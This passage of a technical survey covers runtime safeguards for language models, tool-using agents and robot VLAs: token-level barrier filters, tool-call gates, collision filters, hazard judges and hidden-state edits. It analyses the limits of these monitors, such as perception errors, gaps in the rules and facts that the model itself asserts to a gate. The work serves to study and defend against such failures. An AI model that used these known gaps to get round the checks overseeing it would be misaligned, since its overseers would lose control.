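Blocking is a crude response, since the user loses the whole reply. CBF-LLM intervenes earlier, while the model is choosing the next token. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, use a text classifier as the control barrier function (CBF), so the method needs the token probabilities but no hidden states. If $x$ is the text so far and $h(x)$ its score, a token $t$ may follow only if

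$$h(x\oplus t)\ge\gamma\,h(x)$$

where $x\oplus t$ is the text with the token added and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The filter sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, prove that the result is the permitted distribution closest to the original, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the counterpart of the smallest change to a robot's command.

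Suppose the text so far is "What a lovely evening! The soup was", the classifier measures how positive the text is, and the current score is 0.5. To keep the example small, the model has only three candidates:

| Next token | Model's probability | Score with the token added | Probability at $\gamma=0$ | Probability at $\gamma=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 1 |
| warm | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0 |
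| cold | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

At $\gamma=0$, the filter only requires the new score to be nonnegative. It removes "cold" and divides the other probabilities by 0.7. At $\gamma=0.4$, the score must be at least 0.2. This also rules out "warm", which is acceptable in itself but lowers the score too quickly. The model then has to write "delicious", which it would have chosen only one time in five without the filter.

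If the first score is nonnegative and a permitted token always exists, the score never becomes negative. Unlike LiSeCo's guarantee, this one applies to the generated text, but it covers only the score a classifier gives that text.

Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on Llama 3 8B with positive sentiment as the goal, which is much easier to measure than harmlessness. They chose 50 positive openings that the unfiltered model continued without staying positive. A separate language model then rated the finished texts from 0 to 1.

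| Setting | Tokens rejected per text | Positiveness | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0.114 |
| $\gamma=0$ | 368 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.141 |
| $\gamma=0.4$ | 469 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 0.137 |
| $\gamma=0.8$ | 575 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 0.140 |
| $\gamma=1$ | 10,500 | 0.660 | 0.324 | 0.548 |

The filter's own classifier always rated the filtered texts as positive, as the theorem guarantees. In most settings, the outside judge gave them an average score of only about 0.37. This is the clearest case so far of a guarantee for one classifier carrying over poorly to another.

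The results also give little reason to prefer the barrier test to a simple blocklist, which rejects any token that makes the score negative. The 2025 paper describes $\gamma=1$ as the blocklist, but by its own formula the blocklist is $\gamma=0$, which did about as well as $\gamma=0.4$. In the 2024 experiment, which used a single opening, the barrier test rejected fewer tokens than the blocklist. With 50 openings, it rejected fewer only at some settings.

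Judging unfinished sentences causes errors. "You are clumsy" sounds negative, but the sentence might continue "but you have high aspirations!" Miyaoka and Inoue therefore also tried a version that generates several three-token continuations and tests each as a whole. The filter's own classifier, again used for the evaluation, classified every text this version produced as positive. *RBCBF*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, can also rewrite text that the model has already generated.

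### Replacing an agent's action

Refusing is nearly always safe for a chatbot, but not for an agent steering a car. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) introduces a guardrail called ReGuard that replaces a dangerous action with a better one. ReGuard is a separate language model with one billion weights. It encodes a text description of the situation in its own hidden states, so it doesn't need access to the agent's.

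ReGuard uses this encoding to predict a reachability value for each action, which is the smallest safety margin the agent will have after that action if it then acts as safely as it can. ReGuard allows an action if its value is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest value. It learns these values in a simulator from outcomes such as the distance to an obstacle, rather than from people's opinions about text.

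As in the shield example, checking only the next step is not enough. Suppose a shopping cart holds $90 worth of goods, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove two more items before checkout. If it removes items worth $30 and $25, the total falls to $35. If it first removes a $5 item, it hasn't yet broken the budget rule, but it can no longer meet the budget, because removing the $30 item next still leaves $55.

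Pandya and colleagues tested this in a simple driving simulator. When ReGuard chose every action, the car reached its goal in 77% of runs and crashed or left the road in 19%. A controller given the exact positions of all obstacles reached the goal in 85% of runs. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best of the general-purpose language models they tried, reached it in 40%.

When ReGuard intervened only if it predicted danger, it raised the success rate of all three agents tested. A guardrail that stopped the simulation whenever it detected danger had the fewest crashes, but its success rate was no better than with no guardrail. Adding a good recovery policy to that guardrail hardly helped, because the guardrail's one-step monitor detected danger too late for any recovery.

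ReGuard itself overestimates how often its recovery policy will succeed. It recognized only 56% of the actions from which that policy would have failed. On the shopping task, it kept seven of eight carts within a $50 budget, compared with five for the model it was built from. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget, without special training. Eight carts are too few to establish much. The method also needs a simulator with reliable outcomes, which most uses of language models lack.

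### Exact rules for tool calls

Many agents act by calling tools, such as functions that send money or cancel bookings. Each call has a name and a few arguments, so a program can check the call against a rule before it runs. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), typical rules reject payments above a limit or require the user's consent for deletions.

If the rule depends on a finite number of states, the shield computation works as it did for the cart on the track. Suppose an airline's agent must never leave a customer without a flight. There are four states, depending on whether the customer holds the old booking, a new one, both or neither. The state with neither is lost, because the customer can hang up before the agent books another flight. The shield therefore blocks the agent from cancelling the old flight until it has booked the new one. A rule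 applied to each tool call separately might have allowed the cancellation, because the customer asked for it.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write such policies in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents built on five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it. The design guarantees the zero, so the more informative result is that the agents completed about as many tasks as before, provided that the gate reported which rule they had broken. For four of the five models, this feedback led to more completed tasks than a bare refusal. The system can also search for a similar call and prove that the policy permits it.

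A gate can even help an agent complete its tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small hand-written checks can raise task success, because they stop a wrong call from silently corrupting a database that the agent needs later. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies the agent's whole plan before it starts, then uses the plan to guide the agent when the gate blocks a call. Its agents broke no rules and completed 1.7 times as many tasks as agents using the best competing methods. *MENTOR* (2026) similarly combines a shield with advice on what to do next.

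These gates depend on accurate facts, just as a collision filter depends on its sensors. If the agent can assert that a customer has shown identification, a rule that requires identification gives no protection. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) therefore accepts facts only from users and actual tool results, never from the model, and it decides in microseconds.

Someone also has to write the right rules. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a rule that always gives the same answer can still be wrong, and that a policy can pass every test on a benchmark and still have gaps. Harm often comes from a sequence of calls that are each ordinary. Reading a private file and sending an email are both normal, but a policy may need to forbid sending an email after a private file has been read, so the gate has to keep track of what the agent has already read.

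Free text has no such exact condition for harm. The guarantees in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of such gates, cover fixed yes-or-no conditions, not "universal semantic safety". A gate on an email tool can ensure that a message goes only to the customer's own address, but deciding whether the message is harmful still requires judgement.

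## Robot experiments: filtering actions and editing hidden states

Collisions should be a good case for overriding outputs, since a program can measure how close a robot's hand is to an obstacle. In experiments with vision-language-action models (VLAs), overrides prevent most collisions, though fewer than one might expect from a filter with a safety proof. Robots can also receive instructions that are dangerous because of what they mean, such as putting a can of gasoline on a stove. Researchers have tried both overrides and hidden-state edits against these instructions.

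### A collision filter for a VLA

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, put a control barrier function (CBF) filter called AEGIS behind $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The filter can't just keep the robot's hand away from everything, because the robot has to touch the objects it works with. AEGIS therefore has to find out what to avoid:

1. A vision-language model takes the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "Red milk carton".
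2. An object detector finds this object in the image, and depth cameras turn its visible surface into a cloud of points in space.
3. The program removes stray points and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the rest. Another ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand.
4. At each time step, the filter makes the smallest change to the VLA's command that satisfies the CBF condition, with the gap between the ellipsoids as $h$.

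Hu and colleagues set the condition to $\dot h\ge-10h$, so the hand may approach the obstacle at up to 0.1 m/s when the gap is 1 cm. In their model, a command of 1 moves the hand at 0.2 m/s, so even if the VLA sends the hand straight towards the obstacle at this speed, the filter leaves the command unchanged until the gap is down to 2 cm. Computing the correction takes about a third of a millisecond.

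To test the filter, they built SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle in the robot's path. With 50 episodes for each of the 32 scenarios, this makes 1,600 episodes. These are the results when the hand could both move and rotate, in percent:

| Task group | Collision-free, no filter | Collision-free, AEGIS | Task completed, no filter | Task completed, AEGIS |
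|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Goal | 20.0 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 82.8 |
| Object | 18.0 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Long | 16.5 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 46.3 |
| Average | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |

When the hand could move but not rotate, the share of collision-free episodes rose from 18.7% to 77.9%, and the share of completed tasks from 50.9% to 68.1%.

An episode continues after a collision, so a robot can complete its task even after knocking over a bottle. The two percentages still put bounds on how often the robot succeeded without a collision. With AEGIS and full motion, at least 36.4% of episodes were both collision-free and successful (68.9 + 67.5 − 100). Without it, at most 17.1% were. The filter therefore at least doubled the rate of collision-free successes. For the long tasks alone, the bounds overlap, so they don't show whether the filter increased this rate.

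Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a real robot arm, with two tasks and two levels of difficulty. The unfiltered VLA hit the obstacles and the filtered one avoided them. They present this comparison as a video, which shows that the filter can work on hardware but not how often it fails.

### Why a filter with a no-collision theorem still collided

The theorem for AEGIS guarantees that the hand will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and each ellipsoid fully encloses its object. Yet the robot collided in 31% of episodes with full motion. Hu and colleagues blame perception errors, along with parts of the arm that the filter doesn't protect.

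Perception can go wrong at each of the first three steps. The vision-language model may name the wrong object, or the detector may box the wrong part of the image. The cleaning step removes background by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the middle of the cloud, but this can also cut off the neck of a bottle. The hand can then hit the neck even though $h$ is still positive and the filter has satisfied its condition throughout. Since the filter may not react until the measured gap is 2 cm, an error of a few centimetres is enough to cause a collision.

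The failures cluster in particular scenarios, which fits this explanation. A flaw in the control method would probably have spread the collisions more evenly. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports that, for movement without rotation, the share of AEGIS episodes without collisions ranged from 32% to 100% across scenarios. Both extremes occurred on the same task, one with the obstacle near the target and the other with it in the robot's path.

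A separate experiment gives less support to the other explanation, that the elbow or forearm hits something. In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the filter, one protecting only the hand and the other the whole arm, on three other simulated tasks, each with static and with moving obstacles. Averaged over the six settings, the robot collided in 74% of runs without a filter, 29% with the hand filter and 26% with the whole-arm filter. Protecting the whole arm made a clear difference only when the robot was stacking cubes. Unprotected parts of the arm could still matter more on SafeLIBERO, where the scenes are different.

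### Avoiding the obstacle and failing the task

On the shorter tasks, AEGIS helped the robot finish, because without the filter the robot often knocked over an obstacle, which hid the object it was supposed to pick up. But on the long tasks with full motion, the filter reduced the share of completed tasks from 54.3% to 46.3%.

Hu and colleagues blame corrections that take the robot outside its training demonstrations, for example by lifting the hand unusually high. The VLA may then behave erratically and never return to its task. A long task requires several movements past the obstacles, so there are more chances for this to happen.

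Zou and colleagues found a much larger drop in completed runs on their tasks. Without obstacles, the VLA completed between 61% and 75% of runs. With obstacles and the hand filter, it completed only 24% without a collision. They also trained a small neural network, VLA-Stem, by trial and error to take over the motion. It receives the VLA's planned path and the positions of nearby obstacles, and can detour or wait before returning to the path. VLA-Stem completed 53% of runs without a collision.

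Most of this improvement came from finishing the task more often rather than from avoiding collisions. VLA-Stem still collided in 21% of runs, and when picking up a cube it collided slightly more often than the whole-arm filter. It also has no theorem guaranteeing safety, and it was trained on the test tasks, whereas a CBF filter needs no training. But it shows how much an override could gain by taking the robot's task into account.

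### Correcting the plan while it is still noise

English and colleagues apply the barrier earlier, while $\pi_{0.5}$ is still refining random numbers into a chunk of ten future actions, which takes ten steps. After each refinement, their program adds up the planned movements to predict where the hand will be after each action. It then checks all ten positions:

$$B_j\ge(1-\gamma)\,B_{j-1}\qquad\text{for } j=1,\dots,10$$

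Here $B_j$ is the predicted gap after action $j$, minus a margin of 1 cm, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If $B$ is 10 cm now, it must be at least 1 cm after the next action and at least 1 mm after the one following it.

If a position fails the test, the program finds the smallest change to the planned movements that fixes it, then returns the changed plan to the network for the next refinement. The network can then adjust the rest of the plan to the detour, which it can't do when a filter changes a finished command. The program also checks ten actions ahead, or half a second at the rate AEGIS runs, so it can start a gentle detour instead of swerving at the last moment.

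English and colleagues report that with the new method, the robot avoided collisions in 82.8% of SafeLIBERO episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks. With AEGIS, it avoided collisions in 77.9% of episodes and completed 68.1% of tasks. The difference was largest on the long tasks, where the robot completed 76.8% with the new method and 43.8% with AEGIS.

The comparison is unfair, though. The AEGIS figures are identical to those Hu and colleagues published for movement without rotation, and in those runs AEGIS had to find the obstacles with cameras. The new method received their exact positions from the simulator. English and colleagues say they supplied the positions to separate the quality of control from the quality of perception, but that would only work if AEGIS had received them too. The new method's five-point lead in collision-free episodes could come entirely from better information about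 the obstacles.

The robots apparently also had different time limits. Hu and colleagues ended the shorter tasks after 300 steps, but the new method's episodes averaged more than 300 steps in several of those scenarios, and 484 in one. It is also unclear whether the new method's robot could rotate its hand, which matters because the unfiltered VLA completed 54% of the long tasks with rotation and 36% without.

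Extra time can't explain the whole gap in task completion, because in one long scenario the robot completed 94% of episodes in an average of 371 steps, while AEGIS completed 50% in an average of 440. Missed obstacles don't explain why AEGIS failed on so many long tasks either, since about 80% of those episodes were collision-free. Letting the network adapt its plan therefore plausibly helps it finish. Running AEGIS with the simulator's positions and the same time limit would show how much it helps.

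Exact positions did not eliminate collisions either. The method treats every obstacle as a sphere and protects only the hand. In one scenario, 46% of episodes were collision-free, compared with 78% for AEGIS. English and colleagues suspect that their simple shapes left the hand too little clearance.

### A judge that pauses the robot

A collision filter can't stop a robot from putting a phone on a hot stove, because the movement is the same as putting it on a table. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. It pairs each dangerous task, such as placing a power bank on a stove, with harmless ones that need the same movements, such as placing it on a tray.

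They trained four VLAs on the harmless tasks only. The best of them, $\pi_0$, then completed 36% of the harmless tasks and 33% of their dangerous counterparts. The dangerous runs that failed were rarely refusals. In 61% of all dangerous runs, the robot reached the point where harm was imminent, for example with the power bank just above the stove. Counting only completed dangerous tasks would have made the robot look safer than it was.

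Chen and colleagues tried a judge layer. A separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned interaction. If it outputs "refuse", the system replaces the VLA's command with one that holds the arm still. Each check takes about three seconds, so the system runs the judge at the start of the task and again about every 20 steps, and uses the latest result between checks. It can therefore miss a danger that appears between two checks.

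| Hazard | Dangerous scenes flagged (%) | Harmless scenes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100 | 5 |
| Fire | 100 | 33 |
| Privacy | 100 | 0 |
| Personal injury | 93 | 22 |
| Food | 75 | 0 |
| Chemical | 73 | 13 |
| Property | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 77 | 10 |

The judge missed every property hazard. When the robot was about to throw away valuables, the judge rated the risk at 0.1 out of 1, apparently because nobody would get hurt. For fire, it flagged a third of the harmless scenes, so a household robot using this judge would often stop unnecessarily near a stove.

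These figures measure how well the judge classifies scenes, not how many accidents it prevents. An accident can still happen if a correct answer arrives too late. The hold command can also open the gripper, which would drop the mug if the robot were holding a full one above a laptop. The system therefore intervenes mainly before the robot reaches the critical point.

Training is a strong baseline for comparison. When Chen and colleagues added examples of refusals to the training data, the share of dangerous tasks that $\pi_0$ completed fell from 33% to 4%, and it completed just as many harmless tasks as before. On a real robot arm, the rate of dangerous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%. The remaining failures in simulation were mostly on harmless and dangerous twins that look almost alike, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. A runtime judge flagged 93% of the scenes in this category,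 where it could be most useful.

### Weakening dangerous concepts

*SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses similar hazards by editing the VLA's last hidden state before it becomes an action. The researchers first build a dictionary of 128 concepts, such as bowl, knife and gasoline. For each concept, a language model writes 40 instructions that mention it and rates the concept's harmfulness from 0 to 1. The researchers then run the VLA on these instructions, record its hidden states and represent concept $i$ by the direction $u_i$ in which those states vary most.

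While the robot is running, SAFE-Dict approximates each hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few concepts and calculates a harm score:

$$h\approx\sum_i z_i u_i,\qquad s=\sum_i w_i\,|z_i|$$

The coefficient $z_i$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present, and $w_i$ is its harmfulness. If $s$ is above 0.85, SAFE-Dict picks the eight harmful concepts that contribute most to the score and removes 60% of each:

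$$\tilde h=h-0.6\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }8} z_i u_i$$

Suppose an instruction to put a gasoline can on the stove gives coefficients of 0.8 for "gasoline", 0.5 for "stove" and 0.6 for "can", with harmfulness ratings of 1, 0.3 and 0. The score is $0.8+0.15=0.95$, which is above the threshold. SAFE-Dict reduces "gasoline" to 0.32 and "stove" to 0.2 and leaves "can" unchanged, which lowers the score to 0.38.

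Because the score is a sum over separate concepts, it doesn't directly capture how they are related. For example, "Move the gasoline can away from the heater for safety", one of the sentences used to build the dictionary, could easily get the same score as an instruction to move the can towards the heater.

Wen and colleagues tested this on LIBERO tasks that they had reworded to make them dangerous, for example by calling a mug "poisoned". The table shows how many dangerous tasks the robot carried out and how many ordinary ones it completed, in percent:

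| VLA | Defence | Dangerous tasks carried out | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 84.7 | 78.6 |
| OpenVLA | Safety prompt | 41.2 | 67.4 |
| OpenVLA | SAFE-Dict | 7.8 | 75.8 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | None | 86.3 | 79.4 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Safety prompt | 44.5 | 69.2 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | SAFE-Dict | 9.1 | 76.9 |

SAFE-Dict stopped most dangerous tasks and lowered scores on ordinary ones by less than three points. However, the test compared it only with a prompt telling the robot to put safety first. The danger in these tasks is explicit in the instruction, so a program that reads the instruction might do just as well. Even a filter for words such as "poisoned" and "gasoline" would probably catch many of the dangerous tasks, and it would be far easier to verify than a dictionary of directions in a hidden state.

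Another result suggests that stopping the robot requires little information about which concepts are dangerous. When Wen and colleagues gave every concept the same weight, including harmless ones such as bowls, the robot still carried out only 8.4% of the dangerous tasks. Any large enough disturbance of the last hidden state may make a robot fail. SAFE-Dict is useful because it mostly leaves ordinary tasks alone, and the weights do seem to matter for that. With equal weights, task success on a different benchmark, IS-Bench, fell from 59% to 52%.

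Another test supports the idea that the directions are specific. Wen and colleagues weakened one concept at a time, and only after the alarm had gone off. Weakening "gasoline" reduced dangerous behaviour on gasoline tasks by 63.5 points and success on similar harmless tasks by 1.7 points. But the alarm presumably went off less often on the harmless tasks, which makes this test easier to pass than one that applied the same edit on every task.

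The IS-Bench results are hard to interpret because the published numbers don't fit their definitions. With SAFE-Dict, the agent reportedly reached its goal in 59.2% of tasks and reached it safely in 72.5%. The second number can't be larger than the first if both are shares of all tasks.

The dictionary also has to cover the hazards the robot will meet. In a test with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, a dictionary built from the reworded LIBERO tasks cut dangerous behaviour on those tasks from 73% to 11%. A dictionary built for IS-Bench cut it to 28%. Much of the protection therefore carried over to a new set of tasks, but the robot performed more than twice as many dangerous tasks as with the matching dictionary. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that SAFE-Dict may miss new kinds of danger and that it doesn't address unstable motion or errors in perception.

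### Where OpenVLA keeps its goal

Wen and colleagues' safety prompt relies on the VLA to obey a prohibition. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested whether OpenVLA can do this. They used ten tasks that share one simulated scene, so the robot could identify its task only from the instruction. When the instruction was a prohibition, such as "do not put the bowl on the stove", the robot carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and completed no task in the other 25. It completed ordinary instructions 78% of the time.

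A linear probe detected the word "not" in the hidden states perfectly at layer 4 and with 76% accuracy at layer 28. But a second probe, which reads the robot's goal, gave similar results for "X" and "not X", perhaps because none of the instructions in the network's fine-tuning data contained a negation.

Srivastava and Aqlan then looked for where an edit could change the goal. They ran OpenVLA on the same image with two different instructions and copied hidden states from one run into the other. At layer 8, copying the states of the instruction's words produced 94% of the shift towards the other task's first action token. At layer 16, it produced only 18%, while copying the state of the prompt's last token produced 77%. Between layers 12 and 16, the information about the goal moves from the instruction's words to the last token, just before the action begins.

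They next tried to redirect the robot to another task during complete runs:

| Edit | Layer | Runs redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector added to the instruction's tokens | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed vectors added at later positions | 12–20 | 0 of 122 |
| States copied once, before the action begins | 16 | 0 of 36 |
| States copied at every action token | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| States copied at every action token | 24 | 15 of 18 |

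Late edits failed because OpenVLA generates an action's seven tokens one after another. Copying the state of the last prompt token at layer 16 changed the first action token almost completely but hardly affected the next five. While generating those five, the network could still attend to the original instruction, which the edit had not changed. The arm therefore moved towards the new goal in one dimension and towards the old goal in the others.

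Copying states at every action token solves this problem, but it isn't a practical safeguard because it requires a parallel run of the model with the desired instruction, and anyone who has that run can use its actions directly. The fixed vector at layer 8 is more practical because it comes from earlier episodes. However, it redirected only 67% of runs (95% confidence interval: 44% to 84%), which is far too unreliable to enforce a prohibition. Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction.

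In contrast to these failures, SAFE-Dict stops most dangerous tasks by editing the last hidden state of the same model. But stopping a robot is easier than redirecting it. To reach a new goal, all the numbers in the action have to change in a coordinated way, while a few wrong numbers can be enough to make the robot miss its original goal. SAFE-Dict also calculates a new edit for each hidden state instead of adding a fixed vector.

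The study covers one model and one scene, and other architectures may behave differently. Most edits had only 18 runs, and zero successes in 18 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) steered robot models that predict future video along with actions. They wanted to help the robots cope with a moved camera or a noisy image, not to prevent hazards. From an analysis of the hidden states, they predicted that steering would work well in two of the models and poorly in a third, and their experiments confirmed this. Engineers could use such an analysis to judge in advance whether steering is worth trying on a particular robot. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) used steering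 outside simulation, to help real robots recover when they navigate unfamiliar places.

### Steering a grasp or a choice

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) apply LiSeCo's projection to robots in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their probe estimates a feature of the robot's behaviour from the hidden state averaged over all token positions, and they add the same correction at every position. They prove that this is the smallest edit that has the required effect on the average. As with language models, the guarantee covers only the probe's estimate of the feature.

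They tested whether $\pi_{0.5}$ would make the preferred choice in four tasks, the last three on a real robot arm. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it did. "Fixed neurons" is Häon and colleagues' method of setting selected neurons to a constant value.

| Preferred choice | No steering | Prompt | Fixed neurons | Linear control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
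| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for the blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for the oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The steered robot chose the safe object in all 50 runs of both object tasks. This is the best result for hidden-state edits on a real robot in these studies, although 50 runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 6%. In the grasping runs, the robot still put a finger in the coffee about a quarter of the time, which is good for a preference but would be poor for a safety rule.

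For each task on the real arm, Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the probes to 50 unsteered runs of that same task, so the probes only had to use the network's hidden states to distinguish a banana from a fork in a familiar scene. A probe that recognizes any unsafe object in any kitchen would be much more useful, but these experiments don't show whether one is possible.

### Geometry, meaning and the one shared task

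In these experiments, both overrides and hidden-state edits were used for geometry and for meaning. HazardArena's judge is an override that deals with meaning, and Buurmeijer and colleagues also used hidden-state edits to limit how high a robot lifts an object. How the system recognizes a hazard matters more than where it intervenes. A depth camera can measure a gap, but recognizing that a fork doesn't belong in a blender takes a learned model with either method.

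The learned model may not need the VLA's hidden states. Srivastava and Aqlan changed the instruction partway through a run and tested which monitors could detect whether the robot had followed the change. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe on OpenVLA's last layer scored 0.88. A classifier given only the camera image and the instruction scored 0.87, so reading the hidden states gave no detectable advantage on this task.

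Only the lifting experiment compares edits and overrides on the same task. The robot had to carry an object while lifting it no more than 10 cm in one test and at least 20 cm in the other. Linear control made the robot respect these limits much more often and still complete most tasks. Prompts had almost no effect, and fixing neurons worked about 74% of the time for the upper limit and never for the lower one.

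Buurmeijer and colleagues also tried two methods that act on outputs. The first generates several plans and picks one that stays within the limit. It succeeded less than 10% of the time even with 100 plans, probably because the VLA rarely generated a suitable one, and it made the model almost seven times slower. The second, action clipping, changes the commanded motion whenever the arm would go too high or too low. It performed well, as the researchers expected for a geometric limit. The lower limit needed a margin of 4 cm because the arm can't rise far in one step.

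Engineers have little reason to edit hidden states to enforce a height limit, because clipping works and they can check it without analysing the VLA. Comparing the two methods would be more interesting on the blender and the oven, where Buurmeijer and colleagues tested no override. They note that their method does not guarantee safety and could work alongside a filter on the robot's actions.

AEGIS would probably need few changes for such a test. If its vision-language model named the fork as the object to avoid, the filter would keep the robot's hand away from it. The robot might then pick up the banana, or it might keep reaching for the fork and get stuck. Linear control has an advantage here because it changes which object the robot tries to pick up. But the filter would still work in a kitchen for which nobody had trained a probe, as long as the vision-language model recognized the fork.

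## Robots that judge danger from learned representations and override the action

Latent safety filters learn to predict hazards that are hard to measure or model from images, then override the robot's action. For example, a robot that lifts an open bag of Skittles by the closed end will spill them. No depth camera can measure how close the robot is to spilling them, because the bag hides the sweets. Even an engineer who knew their exact positions would struggle to write equations for how soft plastic and loose sweets move together.

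### From camera images to an override

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the method and tested it on the Skittles task. They built the filter in five steps:

1. **Train a world model.** They recorded 1,300 runs of a robot arm and the bag: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag without a spill and 150 with one. An encoder turns the images from two cameras into a latent state $z$. A second network learns to predict the next latent state $z'$ from $z$ and the action $a$.
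2. **Label failures.** They marked the images in which sweets had visibly spilled.
3. **Learn a margin function.** A small classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give positive numbers to latent states from safe images and negative numbers to those from failures.
4. **Learn a reachability value.** Reinforcement learning (trial and error) finds an approximate $V(z)$, the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can, and a safety policy that picks the safest action. All the practice takes place inside the world model's predictions, so the robot spills nothing more.
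5. **Override.** Fifteen times a second, the world model predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If $V$ is above 0.3 there, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it carries out the safety policy's action.

The labels cover only spills that have already happened, and the fourth step identifies the earlier moments that made them inevitable. In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one failed run, $V$ turned negative at step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the failure until step 28, when they had fallen.

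### Skittles, M&M's and a black tablecloth

Nobody can compute the exact $V$ for a bag of sweets, so Nakamura and colleagues first checked the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a circle. The filter used camera images and the car's heading, and its safety policy kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states in which the exact solution guarantees safety. A version given the car's exact position kept it safe for 246. In the block task, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the share completed safely from 64% to 80%.

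The test on the real arm used a deliberately bad policy, trained on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by the closed end while a seal inside kept the sweets from falling out. Without the seal, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often about 85% of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which lost one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it. The filter also worked when a person steered the arm by remote control. It blocked a sharp pull on the closed end, slowed side-to-side movements and did not change a lift by the open end.

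Results with unfamiliar objects were more mixed. Nakamura and colleagues trained the filter only on red Skittles bags on a wooden table, then replayed a movement known to cause a spill. The filter prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags, although with one of them it began to intervene before the spill, too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder, which builds on a large pretrained vision network, recognized every package as a bag of sweets, while the prediction network had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

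### What is left of the proof

If $V$ were exact for the world model, the usual proof, which covers any primary controller, would still hold inside the world model. On the physical robot, whether the sweets stay in the bag also depends on errors in the world model, the classifier and the approximate $V$. Nakamura and colleagues therefore say that their implementation lacks formal assurances.

Under some conditions, a proof about latent states does carry over to the physical system. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, derived a safety margin that makes up for errors in the learned dynamics. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, added a second margin for information that the encoder discards. If $h$ is the true safety of the physical state, their bound is

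$$h \ \ge\ -\Big(\frac{L\,e}{\gamma}+D\Big)$$

Here $e$ is the largest difference between the latent state's true and predicted motion, $L$ is the steepest slope of the control barrier function (CBF) on latent states, and $\gamma$ is the CBF's rate constant. Physical states that the encoder maps to the same latent state form a group, and one state in each group serves as the reference. $D$ is the most that safety can drop from a reference state to another state in its group. The CBF must not overstate the safety of any reference state.

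With $L=2$, $e=0.05$, $\gamma=1$ and $D=0.3$, true safety can fall to −0.4. The designer can lower the barrier by 0.4 to compensate, but must then check that the lowered barrier still satisfies the CBF condition.

$D$ can also be infinite. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian give an example in which the encoder records one coordinate but misses another, which grows exponentially and makes the system ever less safe. The latent state never changes and the world model predicts it perfectly, so $e$ is zero. They prove that no monitor that reads only latent states and actions can detect this failure. In a less extreme case, an ordinary camera doesn't show the temperature of a pan on a stove. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied such cooking tasks on a real robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* Their remedies, which used thermal and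 touch sensors, made the robot safer but also more cautious.

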